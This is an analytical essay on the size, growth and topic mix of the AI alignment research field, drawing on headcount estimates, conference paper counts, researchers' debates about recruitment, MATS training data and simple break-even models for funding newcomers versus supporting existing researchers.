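McAleese listed safety organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each one work on safety. The technical list for 2025 totals 604 people at 67 active organisations.

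Some of the apparent growth comes from a better search, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 count missed. The list has 386 people at organisations that existed in 2022, including three that have since closed. If all of these organisations had been as large in 2022 as they are on the list, the technical field would have grown by only 56%. Many were probably smaller, so the real increase is likely between 56% and 100%.

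McAleese also estimates that the technical headcount has grown by 21% a year since 2010, which is probably too low. The model uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This makes the early totals too high and the later growth too slow. One reader who knew the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model.

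The count misses academics who work on safety outside a recognised safety organisation, and company staff who work on it part of the time. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between the two analyses, and it seemed that organisations were being discovered only years after they started. The reader suggested that the true number might therefore be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that the new assumption about past staff explains part of the rise in the earlier figures.

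The headcount depends even more on what counts as safety work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of an annual series that lists the field's research agendas, estimates that more than 1,000 people work on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs. Most of them work at AI companies. Including them would almost triple the technical headcount. The 2025 edition estimates that more than 500 people do this work, so both figures are very rough.

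On McAleese's list, 243 of the 604 technical staff work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, and more than half of the active organisations have five people or fewer. Alignment has therefore grown largely by adding small teams, which favours variety if the teams work on different things.

*Methodology*, which explains how the 2025 edition of the Shallow review was made, puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, a technical staff of 600 in 2025 would grow by about 120 in 2026. Technical research fellowships in AI safety were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year. Some people complete more than one fellowship, but graduates would still far outnumber the new jobs. Either the headcount is growing much faster than 20% a year, or most fellows will not get full-time research jobs at organisations like those on McAleese's list.

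### Counting papers

A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model labeled each paper as AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract, and put work on fairness, ethics and ordinary reliability in separate categories.

| Year | Safety papers | Safety papers as a share of the total | All accepted papers |
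|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold while McAleese's technical headcount doubled. There was about one paper for every six technical staff in 2022 and more than one per person in 2025. Researchers are very unlikely to have become nearly eight times as productive in three years, so most of the increase in papers per person must have another cause.

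The conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of safety papers would have grown by that factor even if their share had stayed at 1%. The rest of the increase comes from a sixfold rise in that share.

Most of the additional papers also came from people outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The project searched the papers' full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Between 2019 and 2026, safety papers with a connection to at least one of them rose from 5 to 150, while the others rose from 4 to 804 and made up 85% of the increase. The 2026 figures cover the 954 papers with available texts. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this result.

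Some of these papers may be the same kind of work as before, relabeled as safety. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts can't distinguish this from a real change of subject. In the 2023 edition of the Shallow review, its co-author Gavin expected alignment's new fame to attract opportunists and people who misused the word "alignment". The number of safety papers more than tripled the following year. The timing is consistent with his prediction, but also with researchers becoming more interested in safety as language models became more capable.

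Outsiders who publish at machine-learning conferences already share most of their methods with alignment researchers. They can therefore contribute quickly, but they are probably less likely than people from distant fields to bring a new framing.

Their arrival also reduces any one funder's influence on what researchers publish. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is credited in 120 of the safety papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder, so it could steer many specialists towards one agenda. But those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, and most authors at these conferences don't depend on its grants. Its indirect influence is wider because it also funds MATS, the training programme that led more of these papers than any other organisation on the project's list.

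### Which topics the papers cover

Two topics account for 48% of the 2,328 safety papers. Interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained model is computing, has 657. Alignment training, which adjusts a model so that it behaves as intended, has 457. The next three are about attacks and defences:

- adversarial robustness, or making models withstand inputs designed to cause errors (298 papers);
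- red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286);
- safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests (199).

These five topics make up 81% of the papers, and the other twelve make up the rest. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical theory of systems that pursue goals, has 27 papers, or about 1%. Control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its users, has 9.

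These proportions depend on what counts as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023, using a broader definition that includes much ordinary engineering. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train an accurate classifier when some training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether a system would let people correct it. By this definition, the questions many alignment researchers consider central are a minor part of the subject.

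They also depend on the source. Conferences favour work that reviewers can check within a few weeks, such as a new method with test results, which could explain why they publish so little theory. The table compares the conference papers with the research listed in the 2025 Shallow review, which includes forum posts, and with the staff on McAleese's list, grouped by each organisation's main topic. The percentages in the last two columns come from adding up the entries on each list.

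| Topic | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Work in the 2025 Shallow review | Technical staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 15% | 22% | 17% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| Control | 0.4% | 3% | 2% |

Theory and control both make up a much larger share of the Shallow review than of the conference papers. Conference preferences therefore probably explain much of the gap, although the review's compilers also try to include small agendas and may overrepresent them. But few organisations employ theorists. McAleese lists about a dozen at active organisations, so theory would be a small part of the field even if conferences accepted more of it.

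Interpretability has a large share on every measure, so conference preferences alone don't explain its lead. The staff figure is the least certain, because McAleese assigns each organisation a single topic and counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability.

### Signs of entrenchment and renewal

A field can concentrate on a few topics without being entrenched if those topics keep changing. At the three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous capabilities, monitoring models, and models that scheme or deceive grew from almost nothing. The overall totals don't show these changes because 91% of the papers date from 2024 or later.

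The Shallow reviews also describe a field that changes quickly. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since people first warned that the field was pre-paradigmatic. The 2024 edition lists discontinued work in a "graveyard", including the agent foundations programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations. The 2025 edition added sections on training a model's character, on written specifications of how models should behave, and on systems of many interacting AIs.

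The number of agendas may have grown more slowly than the amount of work. The 2024 edition describes about 60 agendas and organisations, and the 2025 edition about 70 agendas, while the number of links to papers, posts and other material rose from about 300 to about 800. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that the average agenda went from 5 links to 11 and that most of the new work extended existing agendas.

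This comparison exaggerates the trend, though. *Methodology* attributes the increase in links partly to a more thorough search. The compilers also reorganised the list in 2025 and had to keep it short enough to use. If they merged small agendas to save space, the number of agendas would hardly rise even if the field had many new ideas. They also say they mostly capture work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about, so they will miss some new framings when these matter most.

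Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its agenda. The 2024 edition lists the name of OpenAI's "Superalignment" team in its graveyard. One reader commented that the team itself had dissolved, and a contributor to the review replied that other people were still pursuing its plan to build an automated alignment researcher.

Some of those ideas are old. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces much of today's technical work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems. One was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they can't easily check. It still has its own category in the conference data, with 164 papers. This could be a sign of entrenchment, or it could mean that the problem is important and still unsolved.

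Crowding is a clearer risk in interpretability. In 2023, Gavin suggested with low confidence that its most popular branch, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, probably had enough people. Interpretability still remained the largest topic as the number of safety papers rose from 101 that year to 999 in 2026. If Gavin was right, many of the people who joined later would have contributed more by working on something else.

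Alignment looks concentrated but not yet entrenched, much like computer science since 2017. A firmer answer would need citation data, because a field can change its topics every few years and still rely on the same few papers. Topics that are new at conferences may also have been discussed on the forums for years. In that case, their appearance at conferences shows that machine-learning researchers accepted them, but is weak evidence of when alignment researchers first had the ideas.

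### Safety and ethics

Work on AI ethics deals mainly with present harms, such as biased decisions and a lack of accountability, and overlaps with safety in subject and methods. Roytburg and Miller examined how often the two communities work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Safety and ethics each accounted for about 45% of these papers, and the other 10% used keywords from both.

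In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If the authors who belonged to only one camp had chosen partners at random from both, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a camp. The divide is therefore real, but the 83% figure overstates how strict it is, because 51% of the authors had work that matched both sets of keywords.

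The paper's abstract adds that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the camps, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors, the figure was still 86%. Nearly all of this concentration arises because a few people have many co-authors, as in most research networks, so it is poor evidence of a special shortage of people who connect the two camps.

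A simpler result supports their case better. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects a safety researcher to 16.9% of ethics researchers. If the safety and ethics labels were shuffled among the researchers, the figure would be 21.5%. The two groups are therefore further apart than they would be by chance, but not isolated from each other.

Some separation could be useful, as it was in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Safety and ethics researchers start from different views of what can go wrong with AI, so together they may cover more framings than one merged community would. They would benefit from this only if they exchanged ideas often enough. Co-authorship doesn't show whether they do, since researchers can learn a lot from papers by people they never work with.

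### Alignment's place on the size scale

Chu and Evans found that new work is less likely to displace old work in large fields than in small ones, so what their results imply for alignment depends on its size. The three conferences publish about 1,000 safety papers a year, and somewhat more in a year that includes NeurIPS. Counted alone, safety is at the small end of Chu and Evans's scale. But safety papers also compete for attention with the other papers at these conferences, of which there were about 12,000 in each of the last two years. If its readers are machine-learning researchers in general, alignment is part of a large field.

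The two choices lead to different predictions about how likely a good new idea is to be noticed today. Someone who reads 500 papers a year could cover half of the safety papers but only about 4% of everything the three conferences publish, so an idea is much more likely to be noticed if its main readers are specialists.

The predictions about further growth differ too. Suppose safety goes from 1,000 papers a year to 2,000 while the rest of machine learning stays the same:

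| Readers | Papers a year now | Papers a year after safety doubles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specialists | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Machine-learning researchers in general | 12,000 | 13,000 | 8% |

If specialists are the main readers, crowding is still modest, but alignment's own growth will make it worse. The number of safety papers rose 34% from 2025 to 2026, even without NeurIPS. At that rate, it would reach 10,000 in about eight years. If it doubled every year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would take just over three. People who run fellowships and fund research would then have good reason to consider how each new cohort affects everyone's reading.

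If machine-learning researchers are the main readers, crowding is already severe, but alignment papers contribute little to it. Halving the number of new alignment researchers would barely reduce the number of papers competing for attention. The field would gain more from separate venues, good literature reviews and other ways to help people find the best safety work.

Each boundary probably fits a different part of the community. Five-sixths of the safety papers in 2026 had no detected connection to a specialist organisation or funder, so many of their authors probably read and cite the general machine learning literature. Staff at specialist organisations are more likely to follow the forums and one another's work. Reference lists could show how far the two groups differ. If specialists mostly cite other safety papers and outsiders mostly cite general machine learning, the two groups belong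 to fields of different sizes, even though their papers appear at the same conferences.

Both totals are too low. The first leaves out preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, and the second covers only three conferences, while the twelve that Roytburg and Miller studied published about 17,000 papers a year. But correcting both totals probably would not close a twelvefold gap.

Neither boundary works well for the smallest topics. Agent foundations has had only 27 papers at the three conferences in eight years, so one person could probably read most of its new work, including forum posts. A few more theorists would not overload anyone, and they might give the subfield enough people to develop shared concepts. If the same number joined interpretability, they would be adding to a topic that already has hundreds of papers.

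## What alignment researchers say about adding people

Alignment researchers disagree, mostly in essays and forum comments, about whether the field needs more theorists, more experimenters, or more people at all. They know the work first-hand, but few support their arguments with measurements, and many have a stake in one agenda or training programme. Their arguments are most useful where they imply something an outsider could check.

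### Whether researchers' efforts add up

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team of highly skilled researchers that quadrupled in size would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, newcomers with enough vision to open a promising research direction start their own and do little to speed up existing ones. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early theorists, gained nothing from each other's programmes, and that the arrival of John Wentworth, another theorist, didn't really speed up either programme. He thought good support might double a research leader's speed, but he had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, and none had worked.

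Soares considers this a normal way for a field to develop, but a worrying one if time is short. If every leading researcher's path would solve alignment but take 30 years, the solution would arrive 30 years after the first person started, no matter how many people join.

Soares calls this a crude model and accepts that real paths differ in length, so newcomers save at least some time. How much they save depends on how the lengths vary. The table gives the expected time until the first success if all paths start together and every path eventually succeeds. The average path takes 30 years in each column.

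| Number of paths | Every path takes exactly 30 years | 10 years plus a random wait averaging 20 | A random wait averaging 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| 16 | 30 years | 11 years | 1.9 years |

The random waits are exponential, so the chance of success in the next year is the same however long someone has already waited. The shortest of n such waits averages 1/n of a single one, so the middle column is 10 + 20/n. Going from one path to four saves 15 years, and going from four to 16 saves about four more, but the average stays above 10 years no matter how many paths there are.

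Newcomers' later start matters less than one might expect. If one path in the middle column has been under way for 10 years, it is expected to take another 20. Starting 15 more paths today reduces the expected time to the first success to about nine years.

Several people replied to Soares that most paths probably fail, and that nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. If each path independently has a 10% chance of working, four paths give the field a 34% chance of success and 16 give it 81%. New paths are then valuable even if each takes exactly 30 years, because they make success more likely, though no earlier. They are much less valuable if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption and fail together.

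The answer also depends on the deadline. Suppose each path has a 10% chance of being workable, and a workable path takes 10 years plus the random wait. The chance of success within 15 years is 2% with one path and 30% with 16. The chance within eight years is zero, even with 1,000 paths, because every workable path takes at least 10 years.

Soares made the same point about serial time with another example. In it, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, and the other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Twenty people would finish in 50 years. Forty would finish in 25, and adding more people would save no time because the four long pieces would still take 25 years.

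That limit is higher if much of the work is wasted. Soares suggests that, realistically, 10% of people might do the parallel work correctly, half of the time. The field would then need about 720 people to finish the parallel work within 25 years, more than the 600 technical staff that McAleese counted in 2025. Soares's figures are invented, but they illustrate how a field can benefit from newcomers for quite a while before serial work becomes the only limit.

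Soares says theory is the most serial part of alignment, because researchers may need to find the right concepts before anyone can build on them. Studying how present systems behave is the most parallel part, since many people can make observations at once. His claim is therefore about a particular kind of progress and should not be applied to every new researcher.

His evidence is also limited to a handful of theorists and some famous historical figures, including Einstein and the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Readers pointed out that both benefited greatly from collaborators. Others thought researchers help one another indirectly, because failed approaches show later arrivals which obvious ideas to skip. One reader blamed the culture of the forums, where people earn more recognition for a new framework than for extending someone else's, whereas academic reviewers expect authors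 to build on earlier work. If that is the reason, researchers' efforts fail to add up because of their incentives, which a funder could help change.

Soares's case would be stronger if researchers with different agendas rarely used one another's results even when they had good reasons to, and weaker if new agendas took less time than old ones to produce something that rival schools accept. When his essay appeared, one reader suggested using the history of other sciences as a test, by listing important discoveries and checking whether each had depended on long serial work. That would be a better test than looking at a few well-known geniuses.

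Soares's argument also gives a reason to keep recruiting. He suspects that a field's first generation may be unable to see workable paths, and that progress may require people who grew up with the field's half-successful ideas and are young enough to replace those ideas. A field that stopped taking newcomers would have no second generation. This favours a steady intake over a sudden surge, which brings in many people at the same stage of understanding.

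### Tractable problems and hard ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that growth has filled the field with people who work on problems because they are easy. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He thinks the main cause is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether those results matter.

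Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people join, and half start on hard problems and half on tractable ones. Each year, half of those on hard problems leave, and a tenth of those on tractable ones do. After three years, about six people remain on hard problems and 36 on tractable ones, so the share on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 15%, although nobody preferred easy work at the start.

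But selection of this kind dilutes the work on hard problems without reducing it. If 200 people join instead of 100, about 12 remain on hard problems instead of six. Wentworth's recommendations assume that popular topics also suppress this work by drawing away money, attention or able people. He wants people who work on the hard problems to form a mostly separate community, where colleagues will notice and reward progress on them.

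Wentworth also describes newcomers "flinching away" from the hard part of a problem. If they don't see a way to begin within a few seconds, they turn to something easier and then justify the switch, for example by saying that the easier version will help with near-term systems. He blames this partly on recruitment through university groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These groups mostly supply ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, but he thinks the hard problems require roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

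Admission to training programmes could strengthen the selection he describes. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), an interview with Ryan Kidd, applicants to the MATS programme in practice need some tangible research output. Alice may not have any, though Bob does. The requirement is understandable because selectors have little else to judge by, but it favours problems that yield results within months.

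The small share of theory at machine-learning conferences fits Wentworth's account, but reviewers' preferences could also explain it. One researcher suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute promoted agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, which led many people to conclude that the whole approach was hopeless. If so, theory would have declined even if the field hadn't grown.

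Wentworth assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Two people later reviewed the essay for the forum's annual vote, one giving it −4 points and the other +4. The critical reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. The favourable reviewer found the account of flinching and recruitment insightful, but thought that people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly.

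Another reply, based on the history of AI, was that experts may be poor judges of which work avoids the hard problem. For years, many academics dismissed larger language models as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of intelligence. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was unpopular with many of them, and few noticed the paper showing how predictably models improve with scale. Both turned out to be very important. Wentworth answered that bad work is normal in any field, but that he worries because the bad work in alignment is the work that spreads.

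He exempted interpretability from this criticism, and said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference data, so his charge against the majority of the field depends heavily on how one classifies that topic and how much time is left.

Critics also questioned whether physicists are the right people to recruit. One thought the rarer quality was a willingness to stay confused for years without publishable results, as Darwin and Einstein did. Wentworth replied that physicists' main advantage is their large stock of mathematical tools, which people can also learn on their own. Under both views, funders would have to support people for years with little evidence of whether they were making progress.

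Training programmes could test Wentworth's selection model by following applicants of similar ability who start on different problems. The model predicts that those who start on hard problems will leave or lose funding more often than those who start on easier ones, and that this gap will be smaller among people with broad technical training. To show that growth strengthened the effect, the programmes would also need to find that the gap widened as the field expanded.

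### The case for growth

The simplest argument for growth is that few people have worked on alignment. In 2023, an advocate of a much larger effort compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members in a company of roughly 400. The effort spent on alignment would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the limited results were very weak evidence that the problem was unsolvable.

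This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The technical headcount has roughly doubled since then, and the number of conference papers has risen much faster. If a lack of effort was the main obstacle, progress on the central problems should have sped up visibly. If it hasn't, defenders of growth need to explain why doubling the headcount again would work better.

Another argument is that more people will explore more of the space of ideas. Suppose a field's progress depends on its single best idea, and each researcher produces one idea of random value. What growth achieves then depends on how unequal the ideas are:

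- If their values follow a normal distribution, like people's heights, going from 100 researchers to 400 raises the expected value of the best idea only from 2.5 to 3.0 standard deviations above the average.
- If they follow a power law, in which the chance that an idea's value exceeds x falls as x^(−α), the best of n ideas grows roughly as n^(1/α). Quadrupling the field doubles the value of its best idea if α is 2, and multiplies it by about 3.5 if α is 1.1.

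In the power-law case, 1/α serves as the scale exponent λ. Someone who thinks the best ideas are rare and enormously valuable can therefore be more optimistic about growth than someone who thinks good ideas are fairly similar in value. But the calculation assumes that newcomers' ideas are independent and come from the same distribution as everyone else's. It fails if newcomers mostly copy existing agendas or are much less likely to have an outstanding idea.

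In a debate about whether the field should expand to thousands of people, one sceptic argued that large groups tend towards conformity, and that 10,000 alignment researchers would end up pursuing measures of success that have little to do with progress. Some leading researchers had told the sceptic that their surroundings had become worse for thinking as people with less background arrived, and that newcomers took up much of their time. The other side replied that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of small groups rather than in one organisation or community.

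The same debate included a factual dispute over how many agendas were new. The sceptic saw many new research groups but almost no new agendas, and thought nearly all the current ones were at least five years old. Yet Gavin wrote in 2023 that the active agendas had changed completely in five years. They could disagree because there is no agreed way to count agendas. For example, the sceptic treated eliciting latent knowledge as a new version of scalable oversight, but someone else could call it a new problem. Independent judges could count agendas more fairly if they grouped proposals by their central assumptions, without knowing when each appeared or who wrote it. If the number of these categories rose along with headcount, the case for exploration would be much stronger.

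Growth also looks more useful for experimental work than for conceptual work, as Soares's own distinction between serial and parallel research implies. Fifty people can test 50 models for a known failure at the same time, but adding people may not shorten the wait for the right concept. This is a good argument for hiring experimenters if alignment needs their results.

### What employers and training programmes report

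AI safety has plenty of applicants but too few people who can supervise them. Many technical research fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, and that money doesn't remove this limit. Organisations therefore hire people who need little guidance, which keeps out many promising juniors.

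Hiring this selectively can prolong the shortage. An organisation that hires only independent researchers trains few new ones, so the next round of hiring draws on much the same small group. Fellowships help by letting employers observe someone's work, but some interviewees found three months too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

The interviews are useful testimony about hiring, but MATS describes them as a collection of impressions rather than a quantitative study. They also reflect employers' views of the shortage, and rejected applicants might describe it differently. Some large organisations, for example, had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Comparing teams with different numbers of juniors per mentor would give better evidence. If mentoring is the real limit, juniors should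 become independent sooner on teams with fewer juniors per mentor.

Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks the field could expand faster if it valued the people who build organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he reports that applications from would-be mentors are growing 1.5-fold a year and those from would-be participants even faster. If participant applications doubled each year, there would be 2.4 times as many applicants per would-be mentor after three years. Kidd wants to raise the status of founders, who can create places for other people to work. He admits that his claims have less support than he would like and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest.

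The interviews also show that employers currently want mainly what MATS calls "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an established agenda. "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, are in less demand because a typical organisation has one founder with an agenda and a staff who develop it. MATS still thinks that training people to set agendas may help the field more than training more staff for existing ones.

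If so, hiring is a poor guide to what alignment needs. An organisation benefits from someone who advances its agenda and has little reason to pay someone whose work may replace that agenda. This could produce the concentration that Wentworth complains about even if no employer or researcher avoids hard problems.

### A founding idea or a cumulative science

These disagreements come from different views of what kind of problem alignment is. Those who think it is already a cumulative empirical science expect many modest improvements to add up to a solution, while those who think it still lacks a founding idea doubt that more work on present methods will produce one.

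The two views clashed in the discussion of a later essay by Wentworth on marginal progress. A critic objected that many fields advance through improvements to separate components. AI, for example, advances through better data, network designs, training algorithms and hardware, and the gains mostly multiply. If ten teams each improve a different component by 10%, the whole improves by a factor of about 2.6. Medicine and computer chess work similarly. In such fields, a newcomer can contribute without understanding everything or having a grand vision.

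Wentworth replied that this works only once someone has solved a field's central problem. Deep learning solved it for AI, and the small improvements came afterwards. Before that point, progress on small problems probably won't carry over to whatever approach eventually succeeds. In the critic's example, one of the ten factors is still zero, so improving the other nine achieves nothing. A mechanical engineer in the discussion took a middle position, drawing on experience with surgical robots. When engineers develop a new kind of device, the hard part is often working out what it must do, and even an excellent design is wrong if it meets the wrong requirements. In a standardised field, most of the remaining work is small improvements.

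In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how alignment came to favour the cumulative view, a shift that began around OpenAI's founding in 2015. Christiano argued that people might build human-level AI by extending existing methods, without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence, and that alignment researchers should prepare for that. Ngo thinks the prediction about AI has proved right. But he points out that making such a system safe might still require an understanding of intelligence, so he supports work on agent foundations. The success of deep learning is therefore weaker evidence for the cumulative view of alignment than it first appears.

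Ngo also thinks the shift had a downside. Alignment researchers helped develop the human-feedback training used in ChatGPT, whose launch brought billions of dollars into AI. Christiano doubts that the technique made much difference to ChatGPT's impact. If Ngo is right, adding people to some kinds of empirical work can shorten the time available for theory. In Soares's model, no amount of parallel research makes up for lost serial time.

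Experience with successive AI models provides some evidence about which view is correct. If the cumulative view is right, safety methods developed on one generation will keep working on much more capable ones after modest changes, and researchers from rival schools will adopt them. If the other is right, methods will repeatedly fail in ways that more testing of earlier models would not have revealed. But methods that work on systems people can supervise may fail on systems they can't, which is what worries Wentworth most. Researchers who consider present models a poor guide to future ones will discount even a long run of successes.

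The critic and Wentworth also disagree about how far human researchers need to get. The critic thinks AI systems may become capable enough to take over alignment research before anyone needs a new paradigm. Human researchers would then only have to make those systems trustworthy enough to take over, which is work suited to many careful experimenters. Wentworth objects that people can't safely hand over the research unless they can tell a real solution from one that only looks good, and that by the time they can, they will have solved the core of the problem.

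The choice of whom to recruit may soon depend less on this dispute. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems do more of the everyday experimental work. Even a cumulative science would then need fewer people to run experiments and more to decide which are worth running. However, MATS has not formally checked how accurate its 2024 report on hiring needs was. Employers who expect to want original thinkers in two years are also still mostly hiring people to advance their existing agendas.

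## When to add researchers and when to support existing ones

A funder with money for one more salary can hire a newcomer or give existing researchers more time, tools, assistance or freedom. Supporting existing researchers usually produces results sooner, because they already know the subject. A newcomer may contribute more in the end, so the choice depends partly on how many years of useful work lie ahead.

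### A break-even calculation

Take an experienced researcher's yearly output as 1. Suppose a newcomer trains for a year, which costs a mentor 0.3 of a year's output, and then contributes 0.4 a year. Suppose the same annual budget would instead raise an existing researcher's output by 0.2 a year, starting at once. After T years, the gains are

newcomer: 0.4 · (T − 1) − 0.3

deepening: 0.2 · T

After two years, the newcomer has added 0.1 and deepening 0.4. After five years, the newcomer is ahead by 1.3 to 1.0. The two are equal at 3.5 years. In general,

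break-even time = (y·t + m) / (y − d)

where

- t is the newcomer's training time in years;
- m is the output that the mentor loses;
- y is the newcomer's yearly output after training;
- d is the yearly gain from deepening.

The table changes one of these numbers at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Lower value | Break-even | Higher value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 6 months | 2.5 years | 2 years | 5.5 years |
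| Mentor's lost output | 0.1 | 2.5 years | 0.6 | 5.0 years |
| Newcomer's yearly output | 0.3 | 6.0 years | 0.6 | 2.3 years |
| Yearly gain from deepening | 0.1 | 2.3 years | 0.3 | 7.0 years |

The break-even time changes fastest when a newcomer's yearly contribution (y) is close to the yearly gain from supporting an existing researcher (d). A newcomer who contributes 0.25 a year takes 11 years to break even, and one who contributes only 0.2 never does. Nate Soares guesses that good support might double a research leader's speed, which would make d equal to 1 for leaders. If he is right, and the support costs no more than a salary, supporting leaders is a better investment than adding an ordinary newcomer until the leaders have all the help they can use.

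The formula treats yearly output as fixed. But newcomers may keep improving and eventually mentor others, while each additional assistant probably helps the same researcher less than the one before. Both effects favour recruitment over long periods. The selection effect weakens the case for recruitment if later recruits are less able than earlier ones. An average of 0.4 may also come from a few newcomers with outstanding ideas and many with none.

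### Costs and outcomes of training

All four inputs are invented. Public figures on alignment cover money and careers better than research output, and the most detailed come from the training programme MATS. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For the autumn, it offered $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, or $39,000 over three months. That is 44% more than the summer's $27,000, and the whole increase is for computing.

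If 12 weeks of training were enough, the break-even time would fall from 3.5 years to about two. But some employers told MATS that three months was too short to identify people who can work independently, so many fellows probably need more supervision before they contribute at their full rate.

The burden on mentors is harder to estimate. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors, or about three participants per mentor. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, describes more recent cohorts of about 120 participants and 100 mentors, or about 1.2 per mentor. The number of mentors has therefore grown faster than the number of participants, which is encouraging if newer mentors give as much time as earlier ones did. Neither ratio measures how much of their own research mentors give up.

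MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If a newcomer has an 80% chance of staying after the training year, and the funder spends the money on deepening if the newcomer leaves, the break-even rises from 3.5 years to 4.1. If the funder can't reuse the money, it rises to 5.2 years.

Some alumni would have worked on alignment anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have done without the programme, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment (participants could give several answers). The 80% figure therefore overstates how many people the programme added to the field, although having a mentor may have made those who would have joined anyway more productive.

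MATS lists three early alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. If such work brings powerful AI sooner, alignment researchers will have less time.

MATS has supported more than 500 researchers, who have co-authored more than 160 papers, or about one for every three people. This count doesn't show whether any of the papers changed what other researchers work on. The alumni survey isn't enough to tell either, because it had 123 respondents and successful alumni were more likely to answer. About 10% of alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams. New organisations are valuable if they provide mentors and places for later recruits, and the break-even formula doesn't include this benefit.

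### Moving resources between existing researchers

The gain from supporting existing researchers depends on who receives the support. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated how much American science could gain by redistributing its existing resources. They used a survey that asked 4,003 professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. A professor who would pay much more than others in similar circumstances presumably expects to achieve more with the extra funding or time, so the economists could infer each professor's beliefs about their own productivity.

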